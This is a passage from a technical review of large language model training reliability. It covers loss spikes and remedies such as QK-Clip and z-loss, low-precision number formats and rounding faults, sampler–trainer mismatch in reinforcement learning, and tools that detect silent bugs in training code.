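W_q ← √γ × W_q and W_k ← √γ × W_k

Kimi K2 used τ = 100. If a head's largest score is 400, then γ is 0.25 and √γ is 0.5, so the clip halves both matrices. This halves the queries and keys, and the largest score falls to 100. Another token's score of 396 falls to 99. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 4 to 1, and the top token's attention weight, if only those two tokens matter, drops from 98% to 73%. The clip therefore spreads out a saturated head's attention as well as capping its scores. This example is exaggerated, because the check runs after every step and would normally catch a head when its largest score is just above 100.

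Kimi K2's attention heads share the part of each key that encodes the token's position. Rescaling that part for one head would also change the other heads' attention scores, so the code leaves it unchanged and multiplies the matching part of that head's query by γ instead of √γ.

Over the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads triggered the clip at least once. After that, every head stayed below the threshold of 100, so the clip had no effect. Bai and colleagues report no loss spikes in the entire 15.5-trillion-token run, and plot the loss at every step except at the very beginning. In a small test with a much stricter threshold of 30, clipping had a negligible effect on the loss.

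This is encouraging evidence from a very large run, but Kimi K2 wasn't also trained without clipping for comparison. The threshold also doesn't suit every model. *MUON-RT* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a working model in which 26 to 28 heads exceed 100. Those heads have large scores by design, and clipping at 100 would rescale them all. Clipping doesn't prevent every kind of overshoot either. In *Musec* (2026), both Muon and its clipped version diverged on a small model at the highest learning rate tested.

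Clipping also adds a collective operation to training. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another model trained with QK-Clip, explains that the system takes the maximum score across all data-parallel ranks before rescaling. Without this operation, each rank would compute its own γ, and copies of the same weights could drift apart without triggering an error.

### Output and router scores

Another softmax turns the output layer's raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, into probabilities. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probabilities or the loss, so the loss doesn't keep the scores near zero.

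Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* how Adam lets the model's output scores drift. The gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus the correct answer (1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest). These gradients add up to zero, so a plain gradient step leaves the average output weights unchanged. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its size, which differs greatly between common and rare tokens, so the changes no longer cancel. The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but at the limited precision of real chips, large scores leave too few digits for the small differences that determine the probabilities.

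The usual remedy is z-loss, the penalty that a bug switched off in Trinity Large's training:

penalty = λ × (ln Z)², where Z = Σ exp(score)

Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.0001. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens with all scores at zero, ln Z is 12.2 and the penalty is 0.015. If every score rises by 100, the probabilities stay the same but the penalty increases to 1.26, which strongly pushes the scores back down.

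Other remedies act on the drift directly. One, called centring, subtracts the average output weights after every step. Chen and colleagues propose training only the output layer with a simpler optimizer, which averages past gradients but doesn't divide by their size. On models with 404 million weights, z-loss, centring and the simpler optimizer all improved stability. At the highest learning rate, tuned versions of AdamW failed even with z-loss or centring, while the simpler optimizer kept the run stable.

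In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's scores can grow in the same way. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* proves that no score can exceed the weight matrix's size times the length of the input vector, so HyperP limits the scores by keeping the matrix's size fixed.

DeepSeek had trouble with experts and routing in two much larger models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rewinding restored training only until the spikes came back. The spikes were consistently linked to unusually large values in the expert layers, and the routing seemed to make the problem worse.

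DeepSeek found two remedies. The first, Anticipatory Routing, breaks the immediate link between the router and the rest of the network. At step t, the network processes the data with its current weights but selects experts using weights from a few steps earlier. When a spike occurs, the system rewinds a short way, trains in this mode for a time and then returns to normal. Each step takes about 20% longer in this mode. The second remedy limits values inside each expert, which multiplies two intermediate numbers. DeepSeek restricted one to the range from −10 to 10 and capped the other at 10, so their product can't exceed about 100 in size. DeepSeek reports that the two techniques kept training stable without hurting the models, but it gives no figures from comparison runs and does not establish why they work.

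### Why the same data do not always cause a spike

The best-known experiment on the cause of spikes comes from Google's 2022 training of PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. According to *COPUS*, the run had roughly 20 spikes. The engineers restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it.

Skipping the batches worked, which suggested that they were bad. Chowdhery and colleagues, who trained PaLM, tested this by training on the same batches from a different, earlier checkpoint, and no spike appeared. The data caused a spike only in combination with a particular state of the model.

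Chen and colleagues used high learning rates to make small models unstable. Skipping the batches that triggered a spike and restoring the optimizer's state only postponed the next one. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the models learned less well.

The K2 team's largest run came close to repeating the PaLM experiment by accident. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The team resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again in almost the same place. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there or within four steps. After a longer rewind to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without a spike, though new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. If the run saw the same batches again, small numerical differences that built up over 3,500 steps were enough to prevent the original spike.

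The K2-Horizon runs also allow a comparison between models. The system saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and a rollback in the table is a return to a point before the latest checkpoint.

| Model (weights) | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
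| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion, mixture of experts | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The models with 3.7 and 36 billion weights saw identical batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate, yet one had 226 spikes and the other 33, so the data alone can't explain the difference. Size doesn't explain it either, since the 7-billion-weight model was far less stable than the one with 32 billion. Both of those models used a new kind of normalization that splits each vector into groups so that no single entry can become too large. The K2 team credits it with much better stability, but the smaller model was still rolled back 43 times.

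The learning-rate schedule may affect when spikes occur. In the 0.9-billion-weight run, whose learning rate fell steadily, 91% of spikes came in the first 40% of training. The other runs kept the rate at its peak, and only 43% to 67% of their spikes came that early. K2-V2, whose rate also fell, had most of its spikes early too. The team suspects that the constant rate explains the later spikes, though the runs differed in other ways.

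### Preventing spikes or rewinding

Rewinding works for spikes of any origin, even if no one understands the cause. The amount of training lost depends on how far back the run has to go. The 40 rollbacks of the 375-billion-weight model each discarded more than 250 steps, for a total of at least 10,000 steps, or 2% of the run. The deepest discarded 4,217 steps, about 141 billion tokens. Automatic rewinding can also get stuck. Near step 200,520, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past the failure. The team deliberately left this loop possible, because an engineer can tell from repeated failures at one step which checkpoint to distrust.

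Many spikes don't justify a rewind. Half of those in the final version of phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer. The K2-V2 team rewound only after wide spikes. The Ling developers skip the update when they detect a spike and mix the skipped data into later batches, which loses little more than one step of training.

Prevention is better than rewinding when the cause of a spike keeps growing, as attention scores can, because a rewind returns the model to a state in which the growth is already under way. QK-Clip and z-loss add little computation, and a developer can reserve DeepSeek's routing mode, which uses more computation, for emergencies. Lowering the learning rate to prevent spikes raises the final loss. Removing every narrow spike may bring little benefit. The K2-Horizon models with 7 and 36 billion weights had 403 and 30 spikes, respectively, in their final runs, but their loss curves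 have almost the same shape once each is divided by its final value.

A smooth loss curve can also hide instability. A plot of the final run omits the discarded branches, which contained 69% of the spikes in phase 1 of the largest K2-Horizon run. Even a run that never spiked may be close to diverging. Chen and colleagues trained two 404-million-weight models at different learning rates, each on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the usual amount for that size. Their loss curves were nearly identical for most of training. Then the loss of the model with the higher learning rate began to rise and never recovered, while its output scores grew faster and faster.

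## Rounding, number formats and repeatable results

Chips store each number in a fixed number of bits, so they round the result of almost every calculation in a training run. Most rounding errors are tiny and cancel out, but those that don't can stop weights from updating or make training diverge even when the recipe is sound. Rounding also makes two correct runs of the same recipe differ. This is a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where two programs should compute the same probabilities.

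### Number formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2:

value = ±1.f × 2^e

The exponent e sets the size of the number, and the fraction f holds its remaining digits. Extra exponent bits widen a format's range, and extra fraction bits put neighbouring values closer together. The spacing doubles at each power of two, so large numbers are further apart than small ones.

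| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Next value above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |
| fp8 (common variant) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1.125 |
| fp4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

Shorter formats take less memory and less time to send between chips, and recent chips multiply them faster.

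In fp16, numbers below about 0.00006 lose precision and the smallest round to zero, so small gradients can be lost. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard remedy, loss scaling. The code multiplies the loss by a large factor S, which scales every gradient by S, then divides the gradients by S before the update. All ranks have to check for overflow and agree on S. bf16 has the same range as fp32 and doesn't need loss scaling, so it became the default for training large models, even though its values are eight times further apart than those of fp16.

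Ignoring sign, fp4 has only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. It is usable only because small blocks of numbers share a scale. In Nvidia's version, NVFP4, a block has 16 numbers. If the largest is 0.06, a scale of 0.01 allows the values 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.015, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06. If the block also contains an outlier of 0.6, the scale rises to 0.1 and every number below 0.025 rounds to zero.

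### Updates that round to zero

Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Suppose a weight has the value closest to 0.02 and an update should add 0.000005. The sum is much closer to the old value than to the next one up, so it rounds back. A thousand such updates should increase the weight by 0.005, a quarter of its size, but the weight stays the same.

Wen and colleagues used *Plumbline* to find this fault in a setup where AdamW updated bf16 weights directly at a learning rate of 0.000005. Of the sampled weights that a step should have changed, 92% kept their old value, while the loss looked normal. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, and a move of 0.000005 survives rounding only in weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 8% are that small, so about 92%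 would stay the same. The loss can still fall because the weights that do change move in the right direction.

The usual fix is to keep a master copy of the weights in fp32, where neighboring values near 0.02 are only about two billionths apart. The optimizer updates the master copy, and the system makes a new bf16 copy from it for the forward and backward passes. In the example, the bf16 copy stays the same for about 12 steps and then moves to the next value. The master copy of a model with 100 billion weights takes 400 gigabytes.

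Stochastic rounding avoids that drawback by rounding up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. Here the weight has a 4% chance of moving up by 0.00012 and otherwise stays the same, so the average change is the intended 0.000005. After 1,000 updates, the total change is about 0.005, give or take 0.0008.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes the same technique for gradients. The system stochastically rounds the experts' gradients to bf16 before the ranks exchange them, which halves the traffic. Each rank then collects all the pieces it needs before adding them in fp32, because adding them in a ring would round the running total again at every step.

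### Why two correct runs differ

In bf16, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. The values just above 256 are 2 apart, so 257 lies exactly halfway between two of them, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Therefore:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

A kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, splits a long sum among many processors and then combines their partial results. The split depends on the kernel, the type of chip and the batch size, and the number of ranks affects how the system combines gradients. Changing any of these can change the last digits of a correct result. Some kernels use atomic addition, in which each processor adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as that result is ready. The order of the additions then varies even between two runs on the same machine with the same data.

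Two correct computations can give different results only because of rounding and the order of operations. Engineers call this difference the noise floor. Comparing two runs can't reveal a fault whose effect is smaller than the noise floor.

Chatbots can give different answers to the same question even when the software always picks the most likely token. The main cause is variation in how many requests a server processes together, according to a post by the AI company Thinking Machines that Willison (2025) quotes in *11th September 2025*. This batch size changes with the number of people using the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a different batch size makes kernels split their sums differently, which can change the rounding and therefore the answer. Many people had blamed the timing of parallel processors, but a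 typical forward pass contains no atomic additions, the operations whose order depends on that timing.

Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result for a token whatever else is in the batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Zhu, 2025) summarizes the company's test, in which one prompt sent 1,000 times produced 80 different answers with ordinary kernels and one answer with the new ones.

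### The cost of repeatable kernels

A deterministic kernel gives the same bits whenever it receives the same input. It may still give a token a different result in a larger batch, in which case it is not batch-invariant. DeepSeek wanted kernels with both properties so that pretraining, later training and text generation would agree bit for bit.

DeepSeek replaced atomic addition to make the backward pass deterministic. Each processor adds its attention gradients into its own buffer, and a final pass sums the buffers in a fixed order. For the experts, the system fixes the order of the tokens before sending them and gives each sending rank its own area of the receiver's memory.

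Batch invariance was harder, because the usual way to keep a chip busy with a small batch is to split long sums among more processors, which changes the order of addition. DeepSeek wrote two attention kernels that add the terms in the same order. One handles a whole sequence on a single processor, and the other spreads a sequence over several processors to finish the last few sequences sooner. DeepSeek calls the overhead of this method negligible and reports that its batch-invariant matrix multiplication is as fast as the ordinary version in most important cases.

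Other estimates are much higher. *QaRL* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in low precision, cites earlier work estimating that bitwise agreement causes about a twofold slowdown on average. *LoongSage* (2026), a report on a reinforcement-learning system, makes deterministic training optional because it is slower. DeepSeek designed its kernels around its own models, so other developers may not match the kernels' speed without similar work.

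A repeatable run can still be wrong. With deterministic kernels, the bf16 run that lost 92% of its updates would lose the same ones every time. But repeatability lets engineers replay a step to look for a fault, and it could help outsiders check how a developer trained a model.

### Pretraining in 8 and 4 bits

Training "in 8 bits" or "in 4 bits" usually means that the inputs to the largest matrix multiplications have that many bits, while more sensitive operations stay in bf16 or fp32. Developers often use fp8 for the expert or feed-forward layers and bf16 for attention. By 2025, fp8 was established enough that Nvidia used it as the baseline for 4-bit training. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a model with 12 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 stayed close to the loss of an fp8 run and had largely the same benchmark scores.

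Later work compared NVFP4 with bf16. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues trained models with 8 and 30 billion weights. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) covers a mixture-of-experts model that uses 8 billion weights per token, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers one with 550 billion weights in total.

| Model trained in NVFP4 | Tokens | Bf16 comparison | Excess loss in NVFP4 |
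|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, no experts | 1 trillion | full run | under 1.2% |
| 30 billion weights, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | full run | under 0.81% |
| 8 billion active weights | 1 trillion | full run | under 0.6% |
| 550 billion weights, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | short branches | under 0.4% on average |

For the largest model, the Nvidia team took checkpoints at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched to bf16 and continued training for 74 billion tokens. The gap in the table is the difference between these branches and the main run. A full bf16 run might have reached a lower loss than the branches, because the branches started from weights trained in 4-bit.

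Even gaps this small can matter, since lowering the loss by 1% takes about twice the compute on the Chinchilla curve, a rough guide for these models. However, benchmark scores suggest that part of the gap may not matter. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a switch to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens, which lowered the loss but brought no lasting gain on any benchmark. Nvidia therefore used NVFP4 for that whole run. Nvidia carried out or co-wrote all of these studies, and it sells the chips that run the format.

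In Nemotron 3 Ultra, each 4-bit layer uses NVFP4 in three multiplications. The forward pass multiplies inputs by weights, and the backward pass multiplies the output gradients once by the weights and once by the inputs. Before computing the weight gradients, the code applies a random Hadamard transform, a rotation that spreads outliers over their neighbours. It can turn 8, 0, 0 and 0 into 4, 4, 4 and 4, so one large value no longer sets the scale for the rest. Rotating both inputs of the multiplication in the same way leaves the exact product unchanged. The code also rounds gradients stochastically, so the rounding errors tend to cancel over many steps.

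The last 16 layers, the attention projections, the embedding and several other parts of Nemotron 3 Ultra stayed in higher precision. Agrusa and colleagues found such exceptions necessary. With every layer in NVFP4, their 8-billion-weight model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, although a close variant of the recipe had worked for small models in short runs.

They also tested several improvements to Nvidia's 2025 recipe. The largest gain came mainly from replacing stochastic rounding of the gradients with MS-EDEN, which rotates blocks at random and then corrects their scale. Like stochastic rounding, MS-EDEN avoids bias, but it produces smaller errors. Together, the changes reduced the loss gap by 0.24 percentage points in the 8-billion-weight model and 0.36 in the larger one. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked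 better at first. A short test can therefore rule out a disastrous 4-bit recipe, but it is unreliable for choosing between two that work.

The Nemotron 3 Ultra team also used the branches to investigate a divergence late in the run. When they continued from the 16-trillion-token checkpoint in bf16, the loss diverged in much the same way, so 4-bit arithmetic after that checkpoint was not necessary for the divergence. The test doesn't rule out that the earlier 4-bit training had left the weights in a bad state.

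### A rounding error that always pointed the same way

Rounding can also make the training of a small model fail when it is done in 16 bits. For more than two years, users reported that GPT-2 models trained in bf16 with flash attention (which computes attention block by block to save memory) ran normally for several thousand steps before the loss exploded. Qiu and Yao traced the cause in a 12-layer model in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025). They recorded the order of the batches in a failed run and reused it in every test, so that only the arithmetic changed.

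Computing attention in one piece didn't help, which ruled out the block-by-block method as the cause. Replacing flash attention in only the second layer prevented the explosion. Qiu and Yao then narrowed the fault to one sum, in which an attention head adds up the value vectors of earlier tokens, each multiplied by its attention weight. Computing this sum in fp32 was enough to keep training stable.

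Flash attention subtracts the largest score in a row before applying the exponential function, so the token with that score gets a provisional weight of exactly 1. If two tokens tie for the largest score, both get a weight of 1, and the code adds their bf16 value vectors unchanged. In the faulty head, some entries of these vectors were mostly negative.

If both values lie between −2 and −4, where bf16 values are 1/64 apart, their sum lies between −4 and −8, where the spacing is 1/32. About half of such sums therefore fall exactly midway between two bf16 values. The rule for ties would normally round half of these up and half down. But the total also includes tiny amounts from other tokens, which push it just past the midpoint, so it rounds to the more negative value. In one example, an exact sum of −4.70399 became −4.71875.

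The backward pass multiplies the attention output by its gradient. For the affected entries, this gradient was also negative, so the error in the product was usually positive. Because the vectors involved were similar across tokens and steps, the error kept pushing the query weights in nearly the same direction, and the weights grew until the loss exploded.

Qiu and Yao fixed the fault by subtracting a different number whenever scores tie, which keeps every provisional weight below 1. This leaves the softmax unchanged in exact arithmetic, so the fix changes only the rounding. With the fix, the model trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion, which is strong evidence for their explanation. But they tested it only on GPT-2 models and don't know whether the same mechanism affects much larger models or 8-bit formats.

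Developers could easily mistake a numerical fault like this one for a bad training recipe. Qiu and Yao suggest that query-key normalization prevents such failures by breaking up the repeated pattern. A developer who tried normalization first might have concluded that the architecture was unstable, although the same architecture trained well with more precise arithmetic.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

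In reinforcement learning, the program that writes the answers, called the sampler, is separate from the trainer. Engineers optimize samplers such as vLLM and SGLang to generate text quickly, one token at a time. Trainers such as Megatron process a whole answer at once and compute gradients. The two programs use different kernels and add numbers in different orders, so the same weights give slightly different token probabilities.

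This matters because the training method assumes that the answers come from the model being trained. Let π(y) be the probability that the trainer gives to an answer y, and let A(y) be how much better than average the grader scored it. The correct gradient is the average of A(y) × ∇ln π(y) over answers drawn from π. The actual answers come from the sampler's distribution μ, so a plain average over them is biased. Weighting each answer by its importance ratio removes the bias:

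importance ratio = π(y)/μ(y)

An answer then counts double if the trainer assigns it twice the probability that the sampler does. The ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound in long answers. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.002, the ratio for the whole answer is about 7.4.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this mismatch from a more familiar one, which arises because trainers often make several updates with the same answers. These updates move the weights away from those that produced the answers. Standard methods limit the resulting change in the trainer's probabilities, but they don't correct for a sampler whose probabilities differed from the trainer's from the start.

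Qi and colleagues tested how much the disagreement can harm training. They selected 1,460 maths problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights already solved 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound method should reach nearly 100%. They trained the model in bf16 with GRPO, a widely used method, and did not correct for the disagreement. Accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. The disagreement grew before runs collapsed. For some tokens, one program gave a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0, even though both had the same weights.

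Formats with fewer bits increase the mismatch. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) measures it by the KL divergence, the average of ln(μ/π) over the sampled tokens, which is zero if the two programs agree. With bf16 in both programs, the divergence was about 10 times lower than in any low-precision setup on a model without experts, and 2.5 times lower on a mixture-of-experts model.

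In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding difference can also make the sampler and the trainer choose different experts for a token when two experts have almost the same router score. The token then passes through different weights, and the sampler's and trainer's probabilities for it can differ by much more than the original rounding error.

### Competing cures

The most direct correction is to weight the answers by the importance ratio. A few very large ratios could then dominate the gradient, so developers cap the weight at some limit or discard answers above it. In tests by Qi and colleagues, capping the weights of individual tokens only postponed the collapse, and accuracy peaked at 82% and 88% in the two frameworks. Discarding whole answers with a ratio above 3 kept training stable, but the model learned slowly and its accuracy never exceeded 95%.

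Both corrections, as commonly implemented, need an extra forward pass, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds about 25% to training compute. They also leave a gap at deployment, because the updates improve the model as the trainer computes it, but users receive answers from the sampler.

Qi and colleagues argue for switching both the trainer and the sampler from bf16 to fp16. With fp16, even a simple training method reached 99% accuracy without any loss of speed. In a separate comparison, fp16's finer spacing made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. Its narrow range matters less at this stage because pretraining has already settled the typical size of the numbers in the network. Keeping bf16 in the trainer and using fp32 in the sampler also prevented collapse, but made sampling almost three times slower.

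The advantage of fp16 also held for a model with 14 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. Qi and colleagues warn that extremely large models could exceed fp16's range. Using fp16 also means losing the savings of 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which are most attractive for models that large.

For mixture-of-experts models, *LoongSage* records which experts the sampler chose for every token in every layer and makes the trainer use the same ones. This replay removes the largest jumps in probability but not ordinary rounding differences, so the system also supports correction weights and monitors the KL divergence during training.

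Bitwise agreement eliminates the mismatch. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on another reinforcement-learning system, describes how to achieve it. Both programs use batch-invariant matrix multiplication, the trainer runs in deterministic mode, and the kernels add numbers in the same order no matter how many chips share a layer. The two programs then give exactly the same probability to every sampled token. The method works only for some models and settings, and it slows sampling.

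In *Miles v0.1*'s example run, which was already stable, a model with 4 billion weights earned about the same reward with and without exact agreement. Exact agreement is more useful when a run collapses for unknown reasons, because a run that still collapses with zero mismatch must have another fault.

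## Software faults that do not stop the run

Rounding makes two correct programs differ slightly, but a mistake in the training code can make a program compute something quite different from the recipe. The run may still finish with a falling loss. The faulty code often looks right and may give the correct answer on one chip or one kind of data, so engineers search for such faults by comparing the code's results with a reference they have more reason to trust.

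### A mean of two means

Code that averages the ranks' average losses can give some tokens too much weight, and the same fault can occur on a single processor that handles a batch in several passes. Suppose the first of two passes has 10 tokens that count towards the loss, with a mean loss of 4, and the second has 90 with a mean loss of 2. The correct loss is:

(10 × 4 + 90 × 2)/100 = 2.2

Code that averages the two means gets (4 + 2)/2 = 3.0. The gradient is wrong in the same way, because each token should get a weight of 1/100, but each token in the first pass gets 1/20 and each token in the second gets 1/180.

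The two calculations agree when every pass has the same number of tokens. The fault rarely matters in pretraining, which usually packs text into sequences of equal length, but it does matter in later training on conversations, where only the model's replies count and their lengths vary. In October 2024, developers traced the fault to the code for gradient accumulation (adding up gradients over several passes) in Hugging Face's Transformers library and other popular training tools.

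The fix is to add up the losses and count the tokens across all passes and ranks, then divide once. This is still easy to get wrong, because many frameworks average gradients across ranks instead of adding them. If the two groups of tokens are on two ranks and each rank divides its total loss by 100, the ranks get 0.4 and 1.8. Their average is 1.1, half the correct loss, so the code must also multiply the loss by the number of ranks.

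### How common silent faults are

Wen and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, in which 24.3% of the bugs gave wrong results without a crash. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) classifies 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, which split models across many chips. The three most common symptoms were crashes, failed builds and wrong output from a program that otherwise ran normally. In one case, the code that supplied training prompts kept loading the same ones. Of all the fixes, 48% changed ten lines or fewer. Both studies probably undercount silent faults, because they include only bugs that someone noticed and fixed.

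### Checking each part of a run

Amazon's *Plumbline* looks for such faults before a long run begins. Each check compares one part of training with a reference that the code under test did not produce. The reference may be a file from the model's official release, a published recipe, a formula with a known answer, an independent calculation or the run's own saved state. The checks work at three levels.

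Lifecycle checks cover everything around the forward and backward passes. One sends every row of the test data through the framework and compares the resulting tokens and labels with those from the official software. Another fills all the weights with not-a-number values before loading a model, so any weight the loader skips is easy to see. *Plumbline* tests the export of a finished model by training for one step at a learning rate of zero and checking that the exported weights exactly equal the originals. If a check's tolerance could hide a fault, the system plants that fault in a copy of the data and requires the check to catch it.

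Architecture checks run one training step under each setting the framework supports. Convergence checks test whether the run follows its recipe and stays stable. They run the whole recipe, first on a small dataset and then for 100 steps on each of three kinds of text.

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied these checks to five newly released mixture-of-experts models and three frameworks, in 13 combinations. An AI agent ran the checks, and a human reviewer confirmed each problem. They found 61 problems:

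| What goes wrong | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differ from the release | 12 | 11 | Training ignores the token that ends a reply |
| Layers break under parallelism, packing or other kernels | 14 | 6 | A gradient is 8 times too large |
| Failures depend on sequence length | 9 | 1 | Memory use grows with the square of the length |
| Optimizer updates are lost or misapplied | 7 | 4 | Rounding cancels 92% of updates |
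| The resumed state differs from the checkpoint | 5 | 5 | The optimizer loses its step count |
| Conversion alters the checkpoint | 10 | 5 | Expert matrices have rows and columns swapped |
| Jobs on several machines hang or fail to start | 4 | 0 | An exchange of data never finishes |

Lifecycle and architecture checks, which compare the run with a reference, were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Convergence checks were the first to find 21 problems, but only one of those was silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the convergence checks. One such run, of gpt-oss-20b with swapped expert matrices, passed even though its loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48.

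In a test that split DeepSeek-V4-Flash over eight ranks, the gradient for the query-normalization weights was 8 times too large. One all-reduce had already given every rank the complete gradient, but the code then ran a second all-reduce, which added up the eight identical copies.

AdamW would hide much of this error, because it divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size and the factor of 8 nearly cancels. Gradient clipping could still carry the error to the other weights. Suppose the gradient of the affected weights has a norm of 0.1 and the whole gradient has a norm of 1. The error raises the first norm to 0.8 and the second to about 1.28. Clipping at 1 then shrinks every gradient in the model by 22%.

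Losing the optimizer's step count in a restart can change the training that follows. AdamW's running averages start at zero, so at step t the optimizer corrects them by dividing by 1 − β₁^t and 1 − β₂^t. Late in a run, both divisors are close to 1. If a restart restores the averages but resets t to 1, then with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95 the first corrected average is 10 times too large and the second 20 times. The update divides the first by the square root of the second, so it is about 2.2 times too large. When this kind of fault affected a resumed run of GLM-5.3-Flash, the loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, compared with at most 0.02% between repeated uninterrupted runs.

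The counts don't measure how often silent faults occur in general. The frameworks have had little time to support the new kinds of layers, number formats and conversation formats that new models bring, and 28 of the problems appeared in such model-specific parts. A company that has used the same code for years may have fewer problems. But libraries that the frameworks depend on caused 27 of the problems, so a team can inherit a fault without changing its own code.

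### Rules learned from good runs

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, had a silent fault during a training run that took 3.5 months on 384 Nvidia A100 processors. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this fault as its main example. The loss curve looked healthy, but weights that should have been identical on different processors had drifted apart, which made the checkpoints invalid. The paper reports that the developers took ten days to notice the problem and another four to diagnose and fix it. Ten days on 384 processors is about 92,000 processor-hours, or 8.5% of the total that Yu and colleagues give for the run.

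Tensor parallelism splits a layer's large matrices but usually leaves its small normalization weights whole, so every rank keeps a copy of them. The copies stay equal only if every rank applies the same update. If the copies diverge, each rank's share of the matrices can adapt to that rank's copy, and the loss may keep falling. When software merges the shares into one model, it can keep only one copy, which may not work well with the matrix shares from the other ranks.

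Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to catch such faults early. It first runs training programs known to work, such as tutorials, and records their function calls and variable states. It then looks for invariants, relations that hold throughout these runs. One invariant that would expose the BLOOM fault is that all copies of an unsplit weight are equal after every update. Finally, TrainCheck monitors a new run and raises an alarm when the run breaks an invariant.

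Checking relations that should hold in every correct run can be a more reliable way to detect faults than watching the loss curve. For example, copies of an unsplit weight should match each other, even if their values vary from one run to the next. The loss varies between correct runs, so a small deviation is weak evidence of a fault.

*torchtest2* (2026), a later paper on testing, reports that TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. Most of them were in distributed training, compilers and frameworks. The tool also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries.

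TrainCheck needs no second version of the program under test, and it can keep checking after the first step. But it can learn only relations that appear in its example programs, and an unusual training recipe may legitimately violate one of them. The swapped matrices in gpt-oss-20b could also pass an equality check, because every copy could contain the same wrong values.

### Comparing tensor by tensor

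A more direct test is to run the same training step on one device and on many, then compare the results. A fault in code for Megatron-LM shows why engineers don't rely on the loss for this. Tensor parallelism splits the embedding table, so each rank holds the vectors for part of the vocabulary and has to ignore tokens that belong to other ranks. The code computed the wrong set of tokens to ignore, so some tokens got the wrong vectors.

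Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, trained a model with and without this fault. The loss curves took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%. Their tool, also called TTrace, found the fault in 54 seconds from a single step. It compares tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as a weight matrix or a layer's output, and works as follows:

1. TTrace runs the one-device program twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as small as a rounding error. The difference between the two runs sets a threshold for each tensor.
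2. The engineer describes how the distributed program splits each tensor across the ranks.
3. Both programs start with the same weights and run one step on the same data. TTrace records the inputs and outputs of each part of the network, the gradients and the updated weights.
4. TTrace joins the pieces from different ranks into full tensors and compares them with those of the one-device program. It reports any difference above the threshold, and any copies that should be identical but aren't.
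5. To locate a fault, TTrace repeats the test but gives each part of the network the same input in both programs. An error in one part can then no longer spread to the next, so only the faulty part still differs.

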